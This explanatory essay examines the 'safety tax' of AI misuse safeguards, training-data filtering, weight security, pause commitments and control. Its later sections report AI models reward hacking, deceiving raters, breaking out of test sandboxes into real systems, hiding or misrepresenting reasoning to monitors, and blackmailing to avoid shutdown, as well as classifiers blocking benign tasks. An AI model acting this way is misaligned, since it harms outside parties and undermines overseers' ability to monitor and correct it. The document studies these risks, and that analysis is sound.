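Attackers who get past the safeguards may also end up with a much weaker assistant. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, but only 49% and 32.3% when researchers made it work through two kinds of disguise.

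These results suggest that a company has little competitive reason to leave out a narrow safeguard against weapons, but a stronger model may need a broader one. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it was no longer certain that blocking a small selection of bioweapons questions would be enough, because models had become better at real scientific work and well-resourced attackers might want their help. This was why Fable 5's block on biology was so broad. Checking each request has become cheaper, but cautious companies now want to block a wider range of requests.

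### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Classifiers protect a model only while it runs on the company's own computers, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested removing dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it, a safeguard that stays with the model after it is downloaded.

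The filter first searched each document for words associated with dangerous biology. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. A small AI classifier then checked the rest to determine which to remove. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 processors, and the classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the language model.

That share should shrink for larger models, because the computation for training grows with both the amount of text and the size of the model, while the computation for filtering grows only with the amount of text. With the same text and filter, the share for a model ten times as large would be about 0.08%.

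O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered text, and saw no loss of unrelated abilities from filtering. They then tried to restore the filtered-out knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards.

But a filtered model can still use dangerous information given in a prompt or found with a search tool. A second safeguard helped, but no combination the researchers tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. They measured knowledge mainly with multiple-choice questions, which are much easier than helping someone through a laboratory procedure.

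The 0.83% also leaves out what biologists lose. The stricter filter removed every document with enough suspicious words, more than 8% of the main training text. A vaccine researcher might want a model trained on some of that text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users a separate database of the missing knowledge. This would recover some of the lost usefulness, but the company would have to run the database and check who was using it.

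### Protecting the model from thieves

Someone who steals a model's weights (its parameters) can also run it without classifiers. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues examined this danger in a 2024 report for the research organization RAND, and defined five security levels based on which attackers a company can keep out. The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods and considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

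*Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes the first level as protection against amateurs and the third as protection against more advanced criminal groups or dishonest insiders. A company at the fifth level can protect a model that is a priority target for a state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) says such a state may have expertise years ahead of anything publicly known.

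The levels show why security costs more against more capable attackers, though they don't include prices. Ordinary good practice may keep out an amateur. To reach the fifth level, IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national program covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. A company that paid for all of this itself would spend far more than it would on software alone. Its researchers would probably also work more slowly, since they could no longer, for example, keep a copy of the weights on a laptop.

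Companies have a commercial reason to pay for some of this security, because a thief could sell the stolen model or use it to catch up. But the company's own loss is limited to its business, and the public would bear most of the harm if the thief used the model for an attack. RAND studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and found that the bodies behind them believed market forces alone weren't enough.

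### One model with two levels of access

Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered its strongest models in two versions. The November pair share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, it normally goes to Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Both versions cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

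By selling two versions and checking who its customers are, Anthropic can serve a toxicologist without serving a poisoner who sends the same question. But the checking takes work, and honest users who don't qualify still get the weaker model's answers. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organizations could use it, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, though the company was working to extend access abroad.

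Because the two versions differ only in their safeguards, they also allow a comparison that most earlier experiments lacked. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long computer tasks, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards intervened. According to paddo, none of the 66 tasks was about cybersecurity, so these interventions seem to have lowered Fable's score by about 8% without giving its users any protection.

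The size of that loss is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 5.1 points about 7% of the time.

In November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a different test, of scientific research tasks, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. That 0.7-point gap is too small to distinguish from chance. For cybersecurity and protein design, Anthropic's results table gives scores for Mythos but not Fable. The gap in those areas is presumably much larger, because the safeguards are meant to create it. In June, Anthropic said its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on tests of offensive hacking.

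One safeguard can also weaken another. In one of Anthropic's tests of resistance to attack, Fable 5.1's safeguards sent 64% of requests to a weaker model. paddo reports that all the successful attacks came through that weaker model and none through the 2,826 answers from Fable itself.

Anthropic also keeps data from Fable for 30 days by default, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Business customers objected, so Anthropic worked with more than 100 of them on a system that stores the data on computers the customers control. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without data retention until that system was ready.

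### Amodei's list of costly decisions

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, criticized Anthropic's response to a backlash over its leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Amodei replied publicly by listing nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

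Two of the nine are direct safeguards against catastrophic misuse, including Anthropic's strict biology safeguards. Amodei wrote that biologists joke about these and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He also said the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons.

Safeguards also delayed the release of Mythos-class models, the tier that includes Fable and Mythos. Anthropic had such models in February, according to Amodei, but didn't make one generally available until June, when stronger cybersecurity safeguards were ready. In April, it gave a preview to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before launch to double the number working on these safeguards.

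Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Part of the delay was visible to outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public version came less than three months after Anthropic had judged all existing safeguards insufficient. The February date comes from Amodei himself, and some of the time would have gone to ordinary testing anyway.

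The other seven decisions, as Mowshowitz summarizes them, were:

- supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law
- publishing an essay on AI policy
- the dispute with the Pentagon
- supporting export controls
- refusing to sell to companies based in China
- publishing detailed safety reports
- contributing 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Some of these may have been expensive, but they say little about the price of making a model hard to misuse.

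### Why the lost revenue is hard to verify

The cost of the Mythos delay depends on how much Anthropic would have sold without it, which can't be determined from its actual sales. Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, although the public could use a Mythos-class model for only about three days of it. Anthropic suspended that model, Fable 5, on June 12 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1. The company grew despite the delay, but it might have grown faster with an earlier release.

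A shortage of computers makes the loss even harder to estimate. Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to include the model in subscriptions for only the first two weeks, then leave it out until it had more capacity. Suppose a company can serve 100 customers and 130 want to buy. If a safeguard drives away 20, the company still sells everything it can supply. If it had enough computers to serve all 130, it would lose 20 sales.

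Releasing Mythos earlier might also have brought trouble with the government. The June suspension came after officials learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic showed in tests that weaker models could find the same software flaws, but it still lost almost three weeks of sales. If releasing Mythos in February with weaker safeguards would have led to a longer suspension, delaying it may have cost little or even saved money.

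Amodei also had a reason to stress Anthropic's sacrifices, because he was answering a critic. Mowshowitz accepts that the nine decisions had a substantial cost, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. If he is right, voluntary caution doesn't account for the whole loss in those cases. The claim about rivals' sales pitches would be easier to check, since Anthropic and its competitors should have records of customers who chose another supplier because of the biology safeguards.

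### Calvin's criticisms

Calvin's nine criticisms, which Mowshowitz lists in full, are mostly about whether Anthropic is speeding up AI and weakening its promises. Four concern speed: the computing deals, the spending on AI research, an in-house team designing chips, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Amodei said all four predated his call to slow the growth of AI capability.

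Calvin objected that the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy, dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. He also objected to a second, weaker set of rules that places no binding limits on how Anthropic uses its models internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

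The last three concern Anthropic's dealings with government. The first was a letter telling Congress that a misconfiguration best explained the incidents in which Claude broke into outside systems, and that they weren't evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that letter. The second was its draft bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law and, in Calvin's reading, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. The third was its comment about second place. Amodei took responsibility for all three.

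Amodei's list is reasonable evidence that Anthropic has accepted some commercial losses for safety. It doesn't address Calvin's objection about the scaling policy, which concerns what the company will do when safety costs more. A company needs no promise to make it keep a classifier that adds 1% to computing costs, because dropping it would save so little. It would be much more tempted to skip a delay of several months, especially if a rival is close.

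Anthropic was able to hold Mythos back partly because it was several months ahead. Constantin notes that by October, Anthropic itself was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, when everyone knows how capable the teams are, the leader becomes less careful as its lead shrinks.

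## Arguments that preventing loss of control will cost far more

Most of the safety costs that developers have measured come from making models pleasant to use or hard to misuse. Several writers argue that these figures are little evidence of what it would cost to keep control of AI systems much more capable than today's. Some expect that cost to be far higher, and some think nobody yet knows how to keep control of such systems, however much they spend.

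### Safe enough to sell

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a detailed version of the argument about ordinary training in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022). She imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex to do scientific research. Magma's method is essentially RLHF applied to many more kinds of task. When researchers catch Alex lying or doing harm, they penalize it and check that the behavior has stopped.

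Cotra expects this to correct nearly every fault that Magma can see, such as making prejudiced remarks or deleting a customer's code. Those are the faults that would make Alex hard to sell, so Magma could satisfy its customers without reducing the danger that Alex will one day seize power.

Raters reward what they believe to be good, and Alex will sometimes know that they are wrong. Cotra gives the example of the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably get more reward by hiding the fact. A model that is honest except when dishonesty gets more reward will outscore one that is always honest. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". Hiring more thoughtful raters changes which deceptions work, but an always-honest model will still fall short of the best score until Magma has removed every case in which Alex could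 tell that deception would be rewarded more.

In Cotra's scenario, Alex may only flatter and tell white lies while it is in the laboratory. After its release, many copies of Alex do research faster than people can follow, and Magma can judge them only by crude results such as profits. Eventually, seizing control becomes the surest way for Alex to keep its rewards high. If Magma catches and penalizes a failed attempt, Alex may learn to wait for a better chance. Cotra thinks this risk grows as models improve, whereas in the RLHF experiments larger models lost less capability.

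Her argument assumes that companies race ahead and take only the obvious precautions, and even under those assumptions she isn't confident in her conclusion. She also doesn't say that a takeover is extremely hard to avoid. She leaves open whether safer ways of training would be as practical as the easy one or would cost more. Her argument gives a good reason to doubt that customers will pay for control, but she doesn't estimate how much control would cost.

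Some people Cotra spoke to thought training would favor honesty anyway, as a simpler or more natural strategy. She replied that it would be risky to assume that training powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist would miss a strategy that reliably earned more reward. She thought experiments could do little to settle the question in 2022, because models didn't understand their own situation well enough to play the training game. By 2026, models were reasoning at length about whether they were being tested.

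### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic eventually found four incidents.

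In each one, Claude had to break into a machine in a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognized that the company was real, assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and carried on.
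- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the system was real.
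- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

All four models had been through Anthropic's safety training but ran without the classifiers that protect its commercial products. Anthropic at first described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it had changed its mind by September. Its later assessment found that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

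The open connection doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's unauthorized actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave the model internet access, and the model again acted without authorization.

These incidents support Cotra's claim that a model can be good enough to sell and still behave badly elsewhere. Anthropic's checks before release did not detect misalignment this serious. The incidents also show how a safeguard can be practical in one setting and too disruptive in another. The company's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it tested, but they flag so much security work that testers can't use them.

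The incidents don't resemble Alex's patient plan, though. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide their actions. Its newer models also behaved better. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In simulated programming work unrelated to security, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary of its test environment about 60% of the time, while Mythos 5.1 almost never did. Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of these models, so greater capability didn't bring worse behavior here.

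Anthropic suspects that the improvement came largely from removing training tasks that rewarded cheating. Companies have commercial reasons to do that anyway, since customers don't want a programming assistant that cheats.

Cotra had warned that evidence of this kind would be hard to interpret, because test results would improve whether models became safer or just better at recognizing tests. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating that the environment was fake. It was fake, so the results don't establish what the models would do in a real one.

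### How far good behavior carries over

The cost of preventing loss of control depends partly on whether developers can teach good conduct in general or have to find and correct each failure separately. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this with older Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

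The team first trained a model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, but misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed good reasons for behaving well, misbehavior fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much text it fell to about 1%. But training on cases so close to the test didn't reduce misbehavior in separate audits, and mainly made the test less useful as a warning.

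Training on a different kind of example, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, worked as well on the test and better in the audits. The team needed only 3 million tokens of these examples, compared with 85 million for the largest set of test-like cases. When the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In a different experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

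Three million tokens is very little text for training a language model, so these results are evidence against the view that getting a model to behave well across many situations must be expensive. Much of the cost probably comes from finding which examples work, since the team had to try many versions.

But Anthropic says it has used these methods to improve its models since Claude Opus 4.5, and the later models Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 still attacked real systems. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey, who studies the insides of models at Anthropic, added that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. If new abilities keep taking models into situations their training didn't cover, developers will have to keep paying to correct them.

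### A tax that nobody can pay yet

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, are much more pessimistic. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), their book argues that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. They think nobody has an adequate method for preventing this. If so, the safety tax on superhuman AI is infinite for now. When Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that safety would add at least 50% to development time, he was still assuming that a careful project could succeed.

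Their premise is disputed. Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, that the book's case depends on matters that remain open. An infinite tax also needn't last, because researchers may find the missing method. The tax would then be the resources spent on the search, including time.

Jan Leike replies that AI systems could do much of the searching for a lasting solution. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* suggests that a 10-fold or even 100-fold performance tax might be acceptable for this work, since the work doesn't compete for customers. If researchers need to find a solution only once, the size of the tax hardly matters as long as people can afford the total. Suppose the search would take $1 billion of computing with an unaligned AI, and governments and companies could raise $200 billion in time. A 100-fold increase would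 bring the cost to $100 billion, which would be painful but affordable.

The higher figure, a 100-fold increase in cost, is harder to accept if developers have to repeat the research for every new model. Research that would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the model would then cost as much as the model itself.

Leike's plan also needs an AI that is safe enough to trust and good enough to do the research, and people must be able to tell whether its results are right. Anthropic has had Claude autonomously train other models to improve their scores on public alignment tests, but calls measuring the success of such research "enormously challenging". In *Teaching Claude Why*, test-like training examples improved the test score but not the audit results. An automated researcher working towards higher test scores could produce many more gains that don't show up in audits.

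### Why the tax may peak later

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, allows for the safety tax to change as AI improves. His safety tax functions describe how much spending on safety a technology needs at each level of capability. Some problems have a cheap and lasting solution. Error-correcting codes, for instance, let computers send data reliably over a noisy line by adding a little extra data to each message. Other problems, such as computer security, need new work whenever the technology changes.

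If C is the total spent on capability so far and T(C) is the tax needed at that point, the total spent on safety has to be

S = T(C) × C

The peak of the safety tax matters most, because competing developers have to agree to pay it. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should be fairly easy to manage. If safety needed 1,000 times as much spending as capability, even briefly, developers would need extraordinary cooperation.

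A sudden rise in the safety tax is harder to manage than a gradual one. Suppose developers have spent 100 units on capability and 10 on safety, a tax of 10%. If the necessary tax reaches 50% by the time capability spending reaches 110, safety spending has to reach 55, so 45 of the next 55 units, or 82%, would have to go to safety. If the tax reached 50% only when capability spending reached 300, safety's share of new spending would be 41%. It also matters how long the tax stays high, since developers may accept a heavy burden for a few months but not for years.

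Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects the safety tax to peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, so on this view a low tax today is no evidence against a high one later. He thinks the tax for preventing an existential catastrophe is low for AI that is about as good as people at research and strategy, because such an AI would struggle to build up independent power or run a secret AI laboratory. Strongly superintelligent AI could do far more harm, but by then developers should have better theory and a lot of practice. He expects them eventually to find designs for AI that thinks safely without much oversight.

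AI itself can change the tax by doing research. Suppose safety needs one unit of useful work for every ten units of capability work. If AI makes each dollar of capability research ten times as productive but each dollar of safety research only twice as productive, then

necessary tax = 10% × (10 / 2) = 50%

If the two gains were reversed, the tax would fall to 2%. Cotton-Barratt thinks capability research will likely be easier to automate at first, because capability is easier to measure. Safety research may also require better judgment about questions that nobody can test directly. He expects the gap to be widest during mild to moderate superintelligence, when AI may be superhuman in some fields of research but not others.

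Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture, and one reader, Will Aldred, questioned whether the tax would fall after the peak. Aldred gave only a 30 or 40% chance that a superintelligence that did what its developers intended would, by default, reason well enough about philosophical questions to avoid a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt replied that building safe successors mostly requires good reasoning about questions with factual answers, and that developers can train this reasoning on problems whose answers they know.

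### Paying only where it matters

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, argues that some trade-offs will remain no matter how developers build AI. He compares them to a dial with safety at one end and capability at the other. For example, having people approve an AI's plans slows it down, and denying it money or internet access limits what it can do. Some testing improves the product, but testing beyond that takes staff and computers away from the next model.

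If a method has a dial that trades safety against capability, Byrnes expects some developers to turn it towards capability, out of ambition, competition or an urgent wish to solve some problem. He doesn't think this is a reason to reject every such method. He rejects one only if the tax is infinite and the safe AI would also be too weak to do advanced safety research, which is the work Leike wants AI to do. Otherwise he would try to lower the tax, because people are more likely to accept a tax of 0.1% than one of 80%. A reader replied that regulators care more about being able to check the dial's setting than about the size of the tax. Byrnes agreed that checks would help, but thought people would still be more likely to comply if the tax was low.

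Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting and AI safety, thinks developers could be very careful without slowing everything down. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, proposes using costly, heavily checked AI agents only for the few tasks that could lead to a catastrophe. He calculates that making 0.1% of actions 100 times as expensive adds roughly 10% to the total cost. If f is the share of actions that get this treatment and m is how many times as much they cost, then

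extra cost = f × (m − 1) = 0.001 × 99 = 9.9%

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that critical actions normally use as much computing as others. If they are longer and already use 1% of the computing, the overhead is 99%. The same happens if developers can't identify the critical actions precisely and have to treat 1% of all actions as dangerous. Even a 10% overhead isn't obviously small, since Leike thought that level might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

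Gooen suggests that developers could either learn to recognize critical tasks, such as changes to a major company's database, or organize work so that only a few agents ever do them, much as companies already let only a few employees use the bank account. A reader of *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* objected that "top n% of tasks" could mean either the riskiest tasks or those given to the most capable models, and that companies already run classifiers on every prompt. The reply was that classifiers mainly refuse obviously hazardous requests, while Gooen's proposal also covers legitimate work where mistakes would be disastrous.

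Anthropic's search for break-ins shows the promise of this approach and its main difficulty. The company ran a cheap first check on about 481 million transcripts, then limited the more expensive review by Claude to the 9.2 million it flagged, or about 1.9%. But an earlier, narrower search had missed the transcripts containing the fourth incident. And before the break-ins, nobody would have listed these exercises as critical tasks, because everyone involved thought the exercises were cut off from the internet. Gooen accepts that his proposal would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, though he doesn't expect that.

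### The price of readable reasoning

Developers can notice dangerous actions by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This can be fairly cheap, but only while the model does its important thinking in writing. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computing a developer accepts to keep a model's reasoning easier to monitor. The developer can replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons at greater length to reach the same performance. If the smaller model uses half as much computing per token but writes three times as many tokens, the tax is 50%.

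Preventing loss of control may put developers at a greater competitive disadvantage as models improve. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The more a model can do without written reasoning, the more a developer gives up by requiring it. Anthropic is therefore putting more effort into methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly, which shifts some of the burden to research.

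Readable reasoning can also mislead the reader. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

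## The price of delay: what companies gave up for time in 2026

Delay may be the largest part of the safety tax in a close race. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 give some idea of how much delay one company would accept. It held back its Mythos-class models for about four months and later postponed a training run by at least six weeks, but it also withdrew a promise that could have stopped its work for years.

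### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards before the company could go further if a model became able to, for example, help make dangerous weapons. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, that this implied a pause whenever the safeguards weren't ready.

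Anthropic's promise always had an exception. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version went further and let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct them.

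Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and dropped the pause commitment. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons in the first group. It moved stronger security, roughly RAND's fourth level, to the second group and said it could not commit to those measures alone. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

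Anthropic (2026) said it had introduced its current safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, but that higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It pointed to RAND's fifth security level, which RAND describes as currently not possible.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect those models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, "potentially for years", or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Leike's estimates for aligning OpenAI's early models were three to nine months. Most of the difference comes from the need to withstand state-backed attackers, which isn't required to make a chatbot polite.

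The threat of a long pause also put pressure on Anthropic's risk assessments, because the company might have to stop work if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. A safety rule with consequences this severe can make people less willing to admit that it applies. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models hadn't reached those thresholds yet, although he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments.

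Zvi Mowshowitz was less forgiving, and in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he describes the change as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They eventually viewed the change more positively because they preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't keep.

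Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

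Neither promise covers a close race with one careless competitor, the most dangerous situation in the early race models. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it only if it can do so at similar or lower cost, and even then it doesn't promise to delay.

### An offer to slow down together

On June 4, Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself", in which co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro warned that AI might soon design its own successors, a process they called full recursive self-improvement. Quartz reported that Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software.

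Clark and Favaro thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. Tokenfeed reports that Anthropic said it would do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A credible slowdown would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had too. This is hard to arrange because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that cheated could take the lead.

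Anthropic ruled out pausing alone because that would only change who was ahead, so it gave up nothing by offering to pause until others accepted. It also filed confidentially to go public that same week, which gave it reason both to look responsible and to keep going.

Some people doubted there was much reason to slow down. The Internet Governance Project (2026) had published research disputing the idea that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. If that research is right, a pause would give up useful progress for little extra safety.

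More than 1,100 AI workers signed an open letter on pacing AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to news reports listed by The AI Daily Brief. In the letter, as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the signatories asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

By early September, Anthropic had temporarily changed its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the leading companies. He also wanted companies to use the time to put in place serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing.

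### Amodei's case for an extra year or two

Later that month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build new AI, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of AI agents could take over computers across the internet.

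He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study those failures. He believed that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

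Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The other two steps in his plan were for companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and limits, and for those countries' governments to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He warned that some forms of cooperation between companies were legally difficult and would need government support.

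Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development. The heads of two fierce rivals thus both favored restraint, at least if it applied to everyone.

### Models that employees don't want to release

On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Her more than two dozen sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

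The sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

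OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It said it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many employees share their fears. But if the sources are right, releasing a model safely could require much more than a few months' delay, because the companies don't yet know what would make it safe enough. A company that kept the model internal would give up only part of its value, since it could still use the model to do research and build the next one, which is the use that worried Clark and Favaro.

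### Six weeks and 14 days

In his second essay on pacing, on November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, from November to January. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage.

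He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay could use up half of it. He put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that.

Anthropic made other sacrifices at the same time. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Constantin (2026) added in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the pause would last until the company's misuse classifiers improved, and that some launches had been delayed. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others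 were following, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much progress Anthropic gave up by delaying training. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later training stages anyway. Another answered that if Anthropic was secretly racing ahead, someone would probably expose it. The staff transfers are harder to explain as part of the normal schedule, since people working on security can't spend those hours making models more capable.

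Amodei also proposed a legal limit on using new AI to build better AI. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for any model that advances the frontier, as an experiment.

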